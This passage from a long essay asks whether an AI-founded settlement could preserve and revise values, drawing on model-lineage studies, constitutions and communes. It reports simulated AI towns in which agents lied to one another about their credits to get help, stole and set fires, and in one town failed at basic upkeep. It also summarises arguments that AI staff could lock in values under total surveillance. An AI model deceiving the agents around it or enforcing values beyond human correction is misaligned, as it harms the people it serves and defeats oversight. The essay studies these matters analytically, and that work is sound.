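Le also describes a lineage with an equation that allows for a changing world. It follows separate units of knowledge, such as words or facts, and one could extend it to values. A new model learns a unit from fresh data with probability f. If it doesn't, it may still learn the unit from the previous model's output, which passes it on with probability s, the copying fidelity. Between generations, each unit has a probability u of ceasing to be correct because the world has changed. If q_t is the share of units that generation t has right, the share in the next generation is

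q_(t+1) = f + (1 − f)s(1 − u)q_t

and it settles at

q* = f / (1 − (1 − f)s(1 − u))

Le writes φ for f and σ for s. The quantity f is not the proportion of fresh text. When 30 per cent of the text was fresh, the fresh text supplied 40 per cent of the rare words, because even a short sample contains many of them.

Suppose fresh data supply 40 per cent of the settlement's values in each generation, so f is 0.4. If copying fidelity is 0.9 and nothing changes, the share settles at 87 per cent. If copying is perfect but 10 per cent of values stop fitting in each generation, the share also settles at 87 per cent. In the first case, the system would have nothing to teach on the matters covered by the remaining 13 per cent, whereas in the second it would go on teaching the old values as confidently as the others. If both problems occurred together, the share would settle at 78 per cent.

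Without fresh data, the share eventually falls to zero unless copying is perfect and nothing ever changes. The equation has the same form as the one for a settlement where only some children learn from the machine. The machine is the reliable source in that settlement, and a lineage of machines also needs one.

### Rogers' paradox

For a lineage, that source would be people who find things out for themselves, but a machine that answers their questions gives them less reason to do so. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a similar problem in 1988, when he compared people who learn for themselves with people who copy others.

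Suppose settlers want to know the best day to plant. Knowing it is worth 1, and working it out takes time and effort worth 0.3, so those who work it out gain 0.7. Others copy what someone did the year before, which takes no time or effort, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the best day has changed. When hardly anyone copies, copiers are right 95 per cent of the time and do better than those who work it out, so copying spreads. People then increasingly copy other copiers, whose answers may be years out of date.

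Copying spreads because it takes less effort than working out the answer. It stops spreading when copiers are right only 70 per cent of the time, because they then gain no more than people who work out the answer themselves. About 12 per cent of people still do so at that point. Everyone then gains 0.7, the same as if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Le applied the same reasoning to people who ask a model that learns from what people write. In the basic version, the model's accuracy settles at 1 minus the cost of finding out, or 70 per cent in this example. The result is less bleak when that cost varies from person to person. With an average cost of 0.3, the average gain was 0.84, and the people who gained were those with the highest costs.

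Checking helped even more. If people checked the model's answer, which reduced their gain by 0.05, and worked out the answer themselves only when the model was wrong, the average gain was about 0.93. These figures come from equations and simulations, and Le has not tested them with real people.

Settlers might test an AI system's moral advice by using it to judge a hard case and living with the result. For example, a settler who asked how to divide an inheritance could later ask all the heirs whether they thought the division was fair. If settlers recorded the answers, later models could learn from them. But heirs may call a division fair because they got more than their share, so this check would be much less reliable than testing farming advice by seeing whether a crop grew.

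### Values that no longer fit

Le used invented facts to test the effect of a changing world. The training text described 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and some of them moved between model generations. Each version of OPT-125m learned from a mixture of current text and text from the previous model. Each generation started from the same pretrained weights in one design and from the previous generation's weights in the other.

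When nobody moved and 30 per cent of the text was current, models that continued from earlier weights named the right city for 65 per cent of people, compared with 19 per cent for models that started from scratch. When 40 per cent of people moved in each generation, the continuing models named the right city for 28 per cent of people and a former city for another 21 per cent. The models that started from scratch named the right city for 12 per cent and a former city for 8 per cent. Inheriting weights therefore preserved more knowledge, but also more answers that had become false.

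New material did much less harm when it did not contradict the old. In another test, Le replaced the training text in every generation with more recent summaries of research papers. The models handled the new text almost as well as models whose text all came from the same period.

A settlement's values could lack a rule it needs or include an old rule that has become harmful. If people found a new kind of organism on their planet, the machine might have little to teach about how to treat it, but they could add a new rule without giving up an old one. A harmful old rule would be the greater danger. Suppose the machine taught the first three hundred settlers that having many children was a duty. Several generations later, the greenhouses might be unable to feed any more people, but a lineage that copied the duty perfectly would still be teaching it.

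Somebody would have to decide that the duty no longer applied. A fact such as a fictional person's address is either right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether a value still fits. The Moriori, for example, were divided over whether to keep their law against killing when the newcomers came. Changing u in Le's equation would not resolve such a disagreement. People also have reason to call a value outdated when it is only inconvenient. If the machine learned its values from whatever the settlers wrote, it might give up honesty because they had started to lie.

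Keeping an unchanged copy of the original system would help restore values that the lineage had lost. In Le's tests, lineages that kept every earlier training text lost no rare words. Without any fresh data, OPT-125m still had 59 per cent of the original number of rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This is probably because each generation started again from the same stored weights.

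But those weights contained nothing about what had happened since. The settlers could consult the original system to recover a forgotten duty to strangers or a surrendering enemy. If they asked about the duty to have many children, it would repeat the advice it gave the first three hundred settlers, unless someone told it that the greenhouses were full.

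## What happened when copies of one model formed a society?

A spacecraft could carry many copies of its source system almost as easily as one, and the copies could run a town before the first child was born. Even with shared values, they might still be unable to govern themselves or keep one another running. In 2026 the start-up Emergence AI tested whether groups of AI agents could do either.

### Five towns

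*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. An agent is a language model that runs continuously, keeps a memory of past events and acts through software tools. In four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four. Otherwise the towns started out identical, with the same ten roles, rules and set of more than 120 tools. The experiment lasted 15 days.

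Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Agents began with three credits each and could earn more at a regular contest, where they presented their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also accept gifts or steal.

Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed if seven of the ten supported it. A successful proposal could add an article to the town's constitution, create a tool, or create or remove an agent.

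The rules banned violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding, though the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, each with a warning that using it was a crime. The town had a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), a later study based on the released prompts and logs, found that reporting a crime there had no effect and that nobody punished any crimes. Order therefore depended on how the agents were inclined to behave and how they reacted to one another.

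### Who survived

The crime totals below for the single-model towns come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the results. The other figures come from the paper by Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 | 12 |
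| Grok | 0 (all dead within 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals are less certain than the deaths. For the mixed town, the announcement gives 352 crimes, but the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237. The paper says it counted only completed punches, thefts and fires, although at least one of the 237 seems to have been a threat. The announcement does not define a crime. An AI classifier counted 600, but it included attempts, mentions of crimes and suspected lies. The paper also gives two totals for the fires set by one agent, Flora, with 28 in one part and 56 in another. The 237 figure has the clearest definition, and the totals for the other towns may be too high if the company used a looser one.

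Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run of each. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues re-created the Grok town, three runs under the same unenforced rules had between 0 and 33 crimes, so small differences between the towns mean little. All four models were chosen for their low cost, so stronger ones might have behaved differently.

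Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents in the Grok town died because they ran out of energy, not because of crime. Some still had credits they could have spent on recharging. The Gemini town had more than three times as many crimes as the Grok town and lost no agents. News coverage nonetheless made the Grok town look like a society that destroyed itself through violence. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), in Fortune, mentioned its 180 crimes alongside its extinction.

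The GPT-5-mini town is the more worrying case for a restart, because a peaceful group can still fail if nobody attends to the upkeep. Its agents hardly ever broke a rule, but they did not do what they needed to survive, and they cast no votes on the proposals before them.

### Agreement and deception in the Claude town

The Claude agents set up a government almost at once, passing about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, reputation scores and a rule that public claims must be testable. Their instructions had told them not to vote for everything, but 98 per cent of the 332 votes they cast over the whole run, on 58 proposals, were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard 55 to 85 per cent as healthy and anything higher as a sign of rubber-stamping.

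The voting procedure may have hidden some disagreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. Agents who would have voted against a popular measure may often have arrived too late to vote. But the Gemini town used the same procedure, and approval there stayed between 55 and 85 per cent, so the model probably mattered as well.

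Quick agreement would help a new society get started, but it provides little protection against a bad idea. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which agents built on the same model tended to make the same choices, so many of them repeated the same poor decision. A vote among ten copies may reflect little more than one opinion, just as two cultural parents who always agree are no better than one in Enquist's model.

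The Claude agents' relationships were also less varied. Agents could label one another with any of 20 relationship types, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. Those in the Claude town used five types, compared with nine in the Gemini town and twelve in the mixed town.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told another that it had no credits and would shut down without help, while the town's ledger showed that it had credits. Akkil and colleagues used an AI classifier to find suspicious messages and then checked them against the ledger. They left out 11 messages from experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would respond.

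These figures exaggerate the difference between the towns. A false plea sent to five agents counted as five deceptions, and the Claude agents' 29 deceptive messages came from about six episodes. Lies about credits were also the easiest to confirm. In the Gemini and mixed towns, the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out another 17 suspected lies. The Claude agents may have been no less honest than the others, but even with no recorded crimes, they broke the rules, which also banned deception.

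### How neighbours affect conduct

The mixed town had three Grok, three Gemini, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Grok agents broke rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok town. Gemini's rate fell only from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, and two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But the agents' roles may explain part of the change. The conflict mediator, an agent called Anchor with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", ran on Grok in the Grok town but on Gemini in the mixed town. Roles cannot explain everything, because the Grok town's risk researcher had no such instructions and still broke rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions. A fairer test would compare agents with the same roles in both towns, over several runs.

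The Claude agents changed in the other direction, from no violations to three in 8,168 actions, all by an agent called Kade. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules and built a brick monument to the agents that had died.

Emergence AI cites such behaviour as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. A single act of retaliation is weak support for that claim, but it does show that the Claude town had never tested how its agents would respond to serious provocation, because nobody there burned down anyone's home. The Moriori law against killing had likewise worked among people who all accepted it. Engineers who tested a source system only among copies of itself would learn little about how it would treat a settler who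 attacked it.

### What happened when rules were enforced

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to know whether enforcement could keep a town of Grok agents in order. The original software was not public, so they built a smaller version with 39 tools. They used a newer Grok model because the original model had been retired. In their early trials every agent died from lack of energy, so they added paid work. They later made crime more rewarding so there would be enough of it to study. They completed 79 runs across four studies, and each run lasted two or three simulated days.

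Preventing crimes worked better than punishing them. In eight runs where the software blocked every use of a crime tool, agents made 124 attempts and committed no crimes. The town in one of those runs still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

Punishment had much less effect. At first, victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Towns with punishment had more crime than towns without it. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. With a signed record of every action, 92 per cent of those reports could be proved, compared with 42 per cent where proof depended on witnesses. There were 118 crimes in the towns with the record and 154 in the others.

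Anchor committed 86 per cent of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Offenders typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time after being punished, and they also attacked agents that had reported them. Fines had made students more cooperative in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but Anchor had instructions to create conflict and treated being reported as more of it. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes where proof was certain and 28 where it was not, so punishment may work better on agents without such instructions.

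Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping system, and all three designed the rules that blocked crimes, so they had an interest in the result. They limited this problem by registering their plans in advance and publishing every run. The rules guaranteed that blocked agents would commit no crimes, so the number of attempts is more informative. It shows that a town can have no crime while some members keep trying to commit it. Similarly, a source system that locked every storeroom could prevent theft among the settlers, but nobody would know how many of them would steal once the locks stopped working.

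In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town dishonestly. It let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and had innocent agents punished. The victims kept filing complaints, though none succeeded, and no agent proposed removing any member of the dishonest organisation. They had only two simulated days to organise, but they still resembled the Pitcairn islanders, who lived under a bad ruler, Joshua Hill, until the navy removed him.

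### Can agents stand in for people?

Researchers have been building societies of this kind since 2023, when a Stanford team created Smallville, a simulated town whose agents kept up believable routines and spread news. The following year, Project Sid placed up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised jobs, paid taxes and spread a religion. The run lasted four hours. The AI Village had been running for over a year and had grown from four agents to 27 when *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) described it. The paper compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

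Results like these are direct evidence of what AI agents do, but weaker evidence about people. Language models were trained on a great deal of writing about how societies work, and they may be repeating it. Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When players know which round is the last, they have a well-known reason to betray each other at the end. A leading language model did so consistently, but the effect disappeared when Liu removed the game's name and gave the choices neutral labels. The model had probably recognised a famous game rather than worked out what to do. Liu repeated the test only three times, but the result was the same each time.

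Kutasov and colleagues had found that Claude could treat a blackmail scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. Agents in the simulated towns could have treated their situation similarly. In the description of the arson tool, agents were told to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which sounds like a part in a play. Models also often fail to express values that researchers assign to them, so an agent with a human role may not behave like a person in that role.

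It is also hard to tell whether such a town has norms at all. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that studies of AI societies record what agents do without measuring what they expect of one another. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm depends on those expectations. Ten Claude agents that never steal might be following a norm against theft, or each might be disposed not to steal whatever the others do. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling an agent that its neighbours had begun to steal and seeing whether its behaviour changed. The difference matters for the settlement because the children might learn a norm from the machines, but they would not acquire a disposition that the machines got from training.

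### Newcomers and generations

No new agent joined any of the five towns, so nothing passed from one generation to the next. The survivors of the mixed town approved a proposal to create an agent called Lux, drew up a welcome protocol and wrote Lux a letter, but it never appeared.

Other experiments have included newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly chose how much to give to others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and declined with GPT-4o. The choice of model therefore affected how a practice changed over time as well as how it began. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that each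 model tended to change its strategies in one direction, regardless of whether the advice came from the more successful agents.

Births and deaths were more realistic in *TerraLingua* (Paolo and colleagues, 2026). Twenty agents, all using one DeepSeek model, searched for food on a grid and died after at most 100 steps. They could use energy to produce offspring, which inherited their parent's personality traits with random changes. They could also write notes that remained after they died. Runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans, unless everyone died first.

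In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. They lasted only 419 when food was plentiful and agents remembered more of their past, and 108 when their instructions encouraged creativity, because they wrote notes and neglected food and reproduction. Populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps, when agents could write notes but not read them, even though these agents divided their work less, had less shared memory and were less generous.

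Some notes became shared institutions. In one run, early offers to collaborate developed into a formal agreement for sharing energy and then a detailed plan. Later agents could also reject the notes they found. Towards the end of another run, some agents left notes ordering everyone to report to a command post or face punishment. Others answered with manifestos calling for freedom and voluntary cooperation, and then the orders reappeared with threats of destruction. So copies of one model can disagree about how to live, although these agents also differed in personality traits such as dominance.

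This comes closer than the five towns to testing whether values survive their first holders and remain open to revision. But every newborn agent already had everything the model had learned in training, including what sharing and freedom mean, so the notes had to supply only the local details. A child born in the settlement would need to learn all of it.

Liu used simpler learning programs to study newcomers that begin with no skill. In one version, a dying program passed its skill directly to its successor. In another, the skill was lost, and newcomers could learn only from a shared record left by earlier programs. Individuals became about equally capable in both versions. But when Liu gave a completely new group only the shared record, the group did no better than chance in the first version and succeeded about 93 per cent of the time in the second.

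Much of this difference was built into the experiment, because programs that could copy their skills did not write anything down. Liu then made record-keeping a trait that carried a disadvantage and could spread or die out. It rarely spread, even when death destroyed skills, because newcomers could usually learn the task themselves within their lifetimes. The settlers would have even less reason to keep records or teach one another while a machine could answer every question, so someone might have to make teaching a regular duty well before handover.

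## Would a society founded on one set of values last?

A duty to teach would be one article in a founding code. People have founded many communities and states on such codes, and most of these societies did not last a generation. Their founders died or went home, leaving others to decide what the code meant. A source system might never have to leave, and some researchers think its continued presence would let a society keep its first values almost indefinitely.

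### Communes and their rules

Americans set up hundreds of communes in the nineteenth century, some around a religion and others around secular ideas such as socialism. In 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of them. Twenty years after they were founded, 39 per cent of the religious communes were still going, against 6 per cent of the secular ones.

To find out why, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded what 83 communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol or cutting ties with outsiders. People who planned to eat a commune's food and do little work would probably not accept such rules, so strict rules could keep them out and help the other members trust one another. Religious communes that demanded more did last longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference.

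Sosis suggested that people stop asking whether a sacred rule is worth the trouble, while members of a secular commune keep asking about theirs. If he is right, treating a rule as sacred would help it last but also make it harder to revise. If the source system instead explains the reason for a rule, a child can apply the rule to new cases, but can also decide that the reason no longer holds.

Later evidence suggests a smaller role for religion. Bader, Mencken and Parker's *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* followed 454 modern American communes from 1995. After allowing for other differences between the communes, it found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. The number of members, land ownership and how long the commune had already lasted did matter. Religion could still help indirectly, for example by attracting more members.

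Communes usually end when their members prefer to live elsewhere. The settlers could not leave, so their society might last much longer than a commune with the same rules, even if they disliked those rules just as much.

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions have a better record to study, because nearly every state has had at least one. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. States had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The paper estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) puts the average predicted lifespan at 19 years and reports that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years.

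The values in a constitution can survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844 and, by their account, remained authoritarian throughout. Chile, by contrast, kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with large amendments, after becoming a democracy.

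In their theory, the main danger is a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, especially during a war or other crisis. The leader may obey the constitution if other people are likely to resist, or change it instead of abolishing it if it is easy to amend. Constitutions therefore tend to last longer when many people took part in making them, when amendment is fairly easy, and when the text is detailed enough that everyone can tell when somebody has broken it.

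Norway's constitution of 1814 has all three features. Local parishes elected many of the 112 men who wrote it, and 37 of the 112 were peasants. Nineteen of its 110 articles dealt with who would succeed the king or rule in his place. Pitcairn had no such rule when John Adams died, so a founding code for the settlement would need similar detail about who takes over from the machine.

One parliament proposes a change to Norway's constitution, and a later one, chosen at a new election, must pass it by a two-thirds majority. Norwegians have made 316 amendments this way. They ended a ban on Jews entering the country in 1851, gave all adults over 25 the vote by 1913, and gradually moved power from the king to parliament. The constitution lasted 200 years partly because Norwegians could change it when they stopped believing some of what it said.

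The United States is a poor guide, though its constitution is even older. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares that constitution to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117. The constitution has lasted even though it is short on all three of the features the paper recommends, so anyone who studied only long-lived constitutions might copy its weaknesses.

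Survivorship bias affects every record of how long constitutions and communes last. States wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only the American and Norwegian ones survive. Elkins and colleagues reduce the problem by also counting constitutions that failed. The commune figures are less reliable, because communes that broke up quickly may have left no records, which would make the average commune seem to last longer than it did.

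### Law from somewhere else

The settlement's code would also be imported, written by people who had never lived there. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard (2003) asked why borrowed law works in some countries and fails in others. They compared the quality of courts, the extent of corruption and the security of property and contracts in 49 countries.

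How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from France, Britain or Germany. Borrowed law worked better where people had adapted it to local conditions, or where much of the population already knew its principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Countries with neither advantage had weaker legal institutions, which seemed to hold back their economies. Berkowitz and colleagues reasoned that judges, lawyers and citizens develop a law by using it, and that they will not use one they find foreign or irrelevant.

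The study depends on judgements about which countries had adapted their law, and a country with good courts may look in hindsight as if it had. Its ratings also came largely from services that advise investors. The settlement's children would have no older law to fall back on, but the study still suggests they might benefit from rewriting parts of the machine's legal code while the machine was there to explain what each part was for.

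Japan looks like an exception. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) describes how General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, gave his staff a week in February 1946 to draft a new constitution. Most of the Japanese elite wanted to keep the old one and, as Ginsburg and Melton recount elsewhere, hoped that the terms of surrender would let them, but MacArthur overruled them. Yet Japan had still not amended the new constitution in 2025, nearly 80 years later.

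The Americans were replacing the constitution of a state that already worked. Japan had had an elected parliament since 1890, and most adult men had been able to vote since the 1920s. It had trained judges, a civil code based largely on German law, and ministries through which the occupiers governed. Nearly everyone could read. The Japanese also altered the draft, adding a second chamber of parliament and a right to a minimum standard of living. The emperor stayed on as a symbol and supported the change. American protection and decades of economic growth then gave people little reason to replace the new constitution.

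Iraq's constitution, also written under occupation, did much worse. Iraqis voted for it overwhelmingly in 2005, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton say in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul,…* that it failed to stop the country's instability and may have added to it. Two cases cannot isolate the cause, but they suggest that a week of drafting was enough for Japan only because the country already had so much else in place.

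Even Japan's constitution, whose wording has not changed, has been reinterpreted. Article 9 renounces war and bars the country from ever maintaining armed forces. Yet Japan has had what it calls Self-Defence Forces since 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that they could also help defend an ally.

### An interpreter that never dies

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could keep the drafters available to consult. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say an institution with AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

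An AI system that had learned the founders' values in detail could answer questions that the writers of a text never considered. Computers can also copy the system without loss. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage, and a computer takes the majority answer from three copies, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 1 in 3,400, or about 1 in 100,000 with five copies. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could reach them all.

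The institution also needs staff to enforce its stored values. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and many regimes have fallen because soldiers or police stopped obeying. AI staff would have to share the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they think the problem would be easier for an institution without rivals, because it could use systems no cleverer than people, spend years checking each one, and tolerate small differences from the founders' values. Jack Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, which is a reason to doubt that the problem is close to solved, but not that it can be solved.

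AI staff would also have to keep learning as the world changed, and learning might alter their values. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could run several unchanged copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and have them vote. Voting removes random errors but not errors they all share. An institution that feared value drift enough could also avoid questions that might cause it, and in the extreme case stop all work in philosophy and technology.

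Finally, nobody must be able to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could then watch everyone as closely as necessary, even assigning an AI system to each person. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about keeping the staff loyal. They claim only that such an institution is feasible and do not claim that anyone will build one.

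Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, adds that people could make their power permanent in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also expects that future rulers could choose what new AI systems, and perhaps children, will want. Those rulers would not need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. But moral progress could stop if it depends partly on each generation seeing things afresh.

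MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. This is a personal judgement, and others are more doubtful about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls it one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century is unusually important. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large organisations and software systems tend to become rigid and fragile with age because they accumulate adjustments to conditions that no longer exist. Error correction would not help, since it would preserve those adjustments perfectly.

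The settlement meets some of these conditions better than Earth does, because the machine would have no rivals and would control the heat, the food and the schools from the first day. But in this kind of lock-in, the machine never hands over control. If it enforces the society's values forever, the society cannot pass the test of whether its people would keep those values on their own.

Reloading the original AI system would also preserve the founders' mistakes. MacAskill compares it to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Madison owned slaves all his life. A court that always deferred to him would have been faithful to the founding but much worse than the one Americans got.

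### What a single source leaves out

Researchers in cultural evolution doubt that such a society would do well. People improve what they inherit by trying different things and copying what works, and a single source of values gives them less to choose from.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six people play a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Players could improve the remedy along two separate lines, and the best remedies required products from both. In groups where everyone could always see everyone else's work, players copied whoever was ahead, soon all followed the same line, and never found the most complex remedies. Groups whose members were only partly connected explored both lines, and some later combined them.

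Partial connection worked because it combined separation with contact. People who never met could not have put the two lines together. The game was also designed to reward this arrangement, and it had a score. Two villages with different ways of settling quarrels might each have half of a better one, but they would have no score to help them recognize it.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extended Henrich's model to people who learn with AI. It assumed that AI makes the average learner better, which lowers α, but makes learners more alike, which lowers β. Both effects are smaller for people who ask AI for advice and still do the work themselves than for people who let it do most of the work. In one simulation, taking advice reduced α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while handing over the work halved both. Populations that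 handed over the work were ahead at first, but those that took advice overtook them after 18 generations.

Henrich's formula shows roughly why. The table applies these reductions to the fine-meshed nets on the imaginary island, where α was eight fish and β was one.

| How net-makers use AI | Average learner's shortfall from the best net-maker (fish) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners (fish) | Change per generation with 800 learners (fish) |
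|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.4 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| For advice | 5.9 | +2.03 | +0.50 |
| To do most of the work | 3.7 | +0.44 | −0.37 |

Each learner does best by handing the work to the AI, because that brings her closest to matching the best net-maker alive. But if everyone does this, the craft improves only half as fast as it would without AI. When there are too few learners to maintain the craft, it also declines half as fast. Three hundred settlers would be losing difficult skills anyway, so an AI that made everyone's work alike could still be better for them than no AI, though one that gave advice would be better than either.

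Handing over the work benefits each person more than taking advice does, so it took over in simulations where people mixed freely. When Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups that mostly kept to themselves, taking advice could prevail, because the groups that took advice eventually did better and the others copied them. In one simulation this needed only 85 per cent of contacts to be within the group, but in another the share had to be above 90 per cent.

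Zhong and colleagues admit that their model lacks strong support from real data, and the disputes about Henrich's model also apply to theirs. They left out the possibility that people use several AI systems or that AI speeds up each round of learning. Their model is also about skill, whereas people often adopt norms by copying the majority, and variation gives them less of an advantage when they do.

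### Culture that does not need people

Another objection concerns what keeps a culture good for its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that customs have always depended on people to practise them and pass them on. A useful custom, such as a way of settling disputes, tended to spread because it helped its community thrive. A ruinous one did limited damage because it disappeared when its community failed. Nobody had to plan this. If AI systems come to write the stories, choose which ones people see and talk to people all day, a custom could spread without doing anyone any good.

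They do not claim the old check worked well. Slavery lasted for thousands of years with people taking part at every stage, and it benefited the communities that practised it at the expense of those they enslaved. The argument is also a forecast. As an early hint, they mention Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. After its conversations spread online, a few lines of prompting could bring out something similar in models from other companies. But people did much of that spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining.

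Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, thinks a loss of this kind would be hard to notice. People know when they lose a job, but they may not feel a gradual change in what they want as a loss, because they judge their culture by values they got from it. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies, with seats reserved for minorities, to set standards for AI before companies release it. He also argues that a variety of cultures protects a society as a variety of species protects a forest. The comparison is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. His point about noticing also applies to every ordinary upbringing, since children grow up to judge their parents by values they didn't choose.

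Before handover, the settlement would be an extreme case of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, because nearly all its culture would come from a machine that could keep teaching a custom however badly it served the children. After handover, a harmful custom would again threaten the survival of the people who kept it. When a community on Earth failed, others were left to carry on and learn from its mistake, but with only one settlement, the custom and the people would disappear together.

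### Values that outlast their society

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could keep its values for a very long time. Derex, Boyd and Zhong are concerned with how well a group solves new problems. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a society could keep its values and still be bad at solving new problems.

The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in the 1770s, came close to being a society founded on one set of values. They lived in communes, held property in common and did not marry or have children. In the mid-nineteenth century they had several thousand members, many of them converts or orphans they had taken in. Then converts became scarce and fewer orphans came. The Shakers never gave up celibacy, and by the early 2020s only two or three were left.

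The settlement's founding code might require everyone to agree before anyone changes the water ration. This could work well and protect the weakest among three hundred people who all know one another. But if the settlement grew to five thousand, one stubborn person could block a change during a drought. A machine that enforced the rule would preserve the founders' values exactly but leave people without enough water.

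Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilization would be stable if it were willing to stop changing altogether, but they note that one which stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. The settlement has the political conditions for lock-in but not the material ones. An institution that already ruled a rich and well-understood planet might survive without changing, but three hundred people in a place where nobody has lived before could not.

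A founding code could instead fix a few things and leave the rest open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those from sources it accepts, such as voting or moral reflection. Similarly, amendments to Norway's constitution may alter particular provisions but not its "spirit". Someone still has to decide what the spirit is. The men who barred Jews from Norway in 1814 presumably thought the ban fitted the constitution's spirit. The Norwegians who lifted the ban in 1851 had to persuade only one another, but a machine that had learned the values of the men of 1814 might have ruled their amendment out of order.

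### Many traditions or many villages?

A source system might answer the objection about variety by teaching more than one way of life. A language model is trained on text about thousands of them. It could tell the children how Quakers, Moriori and medieval guilds each settled disputes, and let them choose.

This would help most in an emergency. If the unanimity rule failed in a drought, the settlers could ask what other societies had done and start from there. But knowing about a tradition does not give people practice in it, as Japan and Iraq found in different ways when each received a constitution. Derex and Boyd's players also had real remedies to combine, which they had made themselves. The machine's account of a tradition might also be wrong, since models given other people's values often fail to express them.

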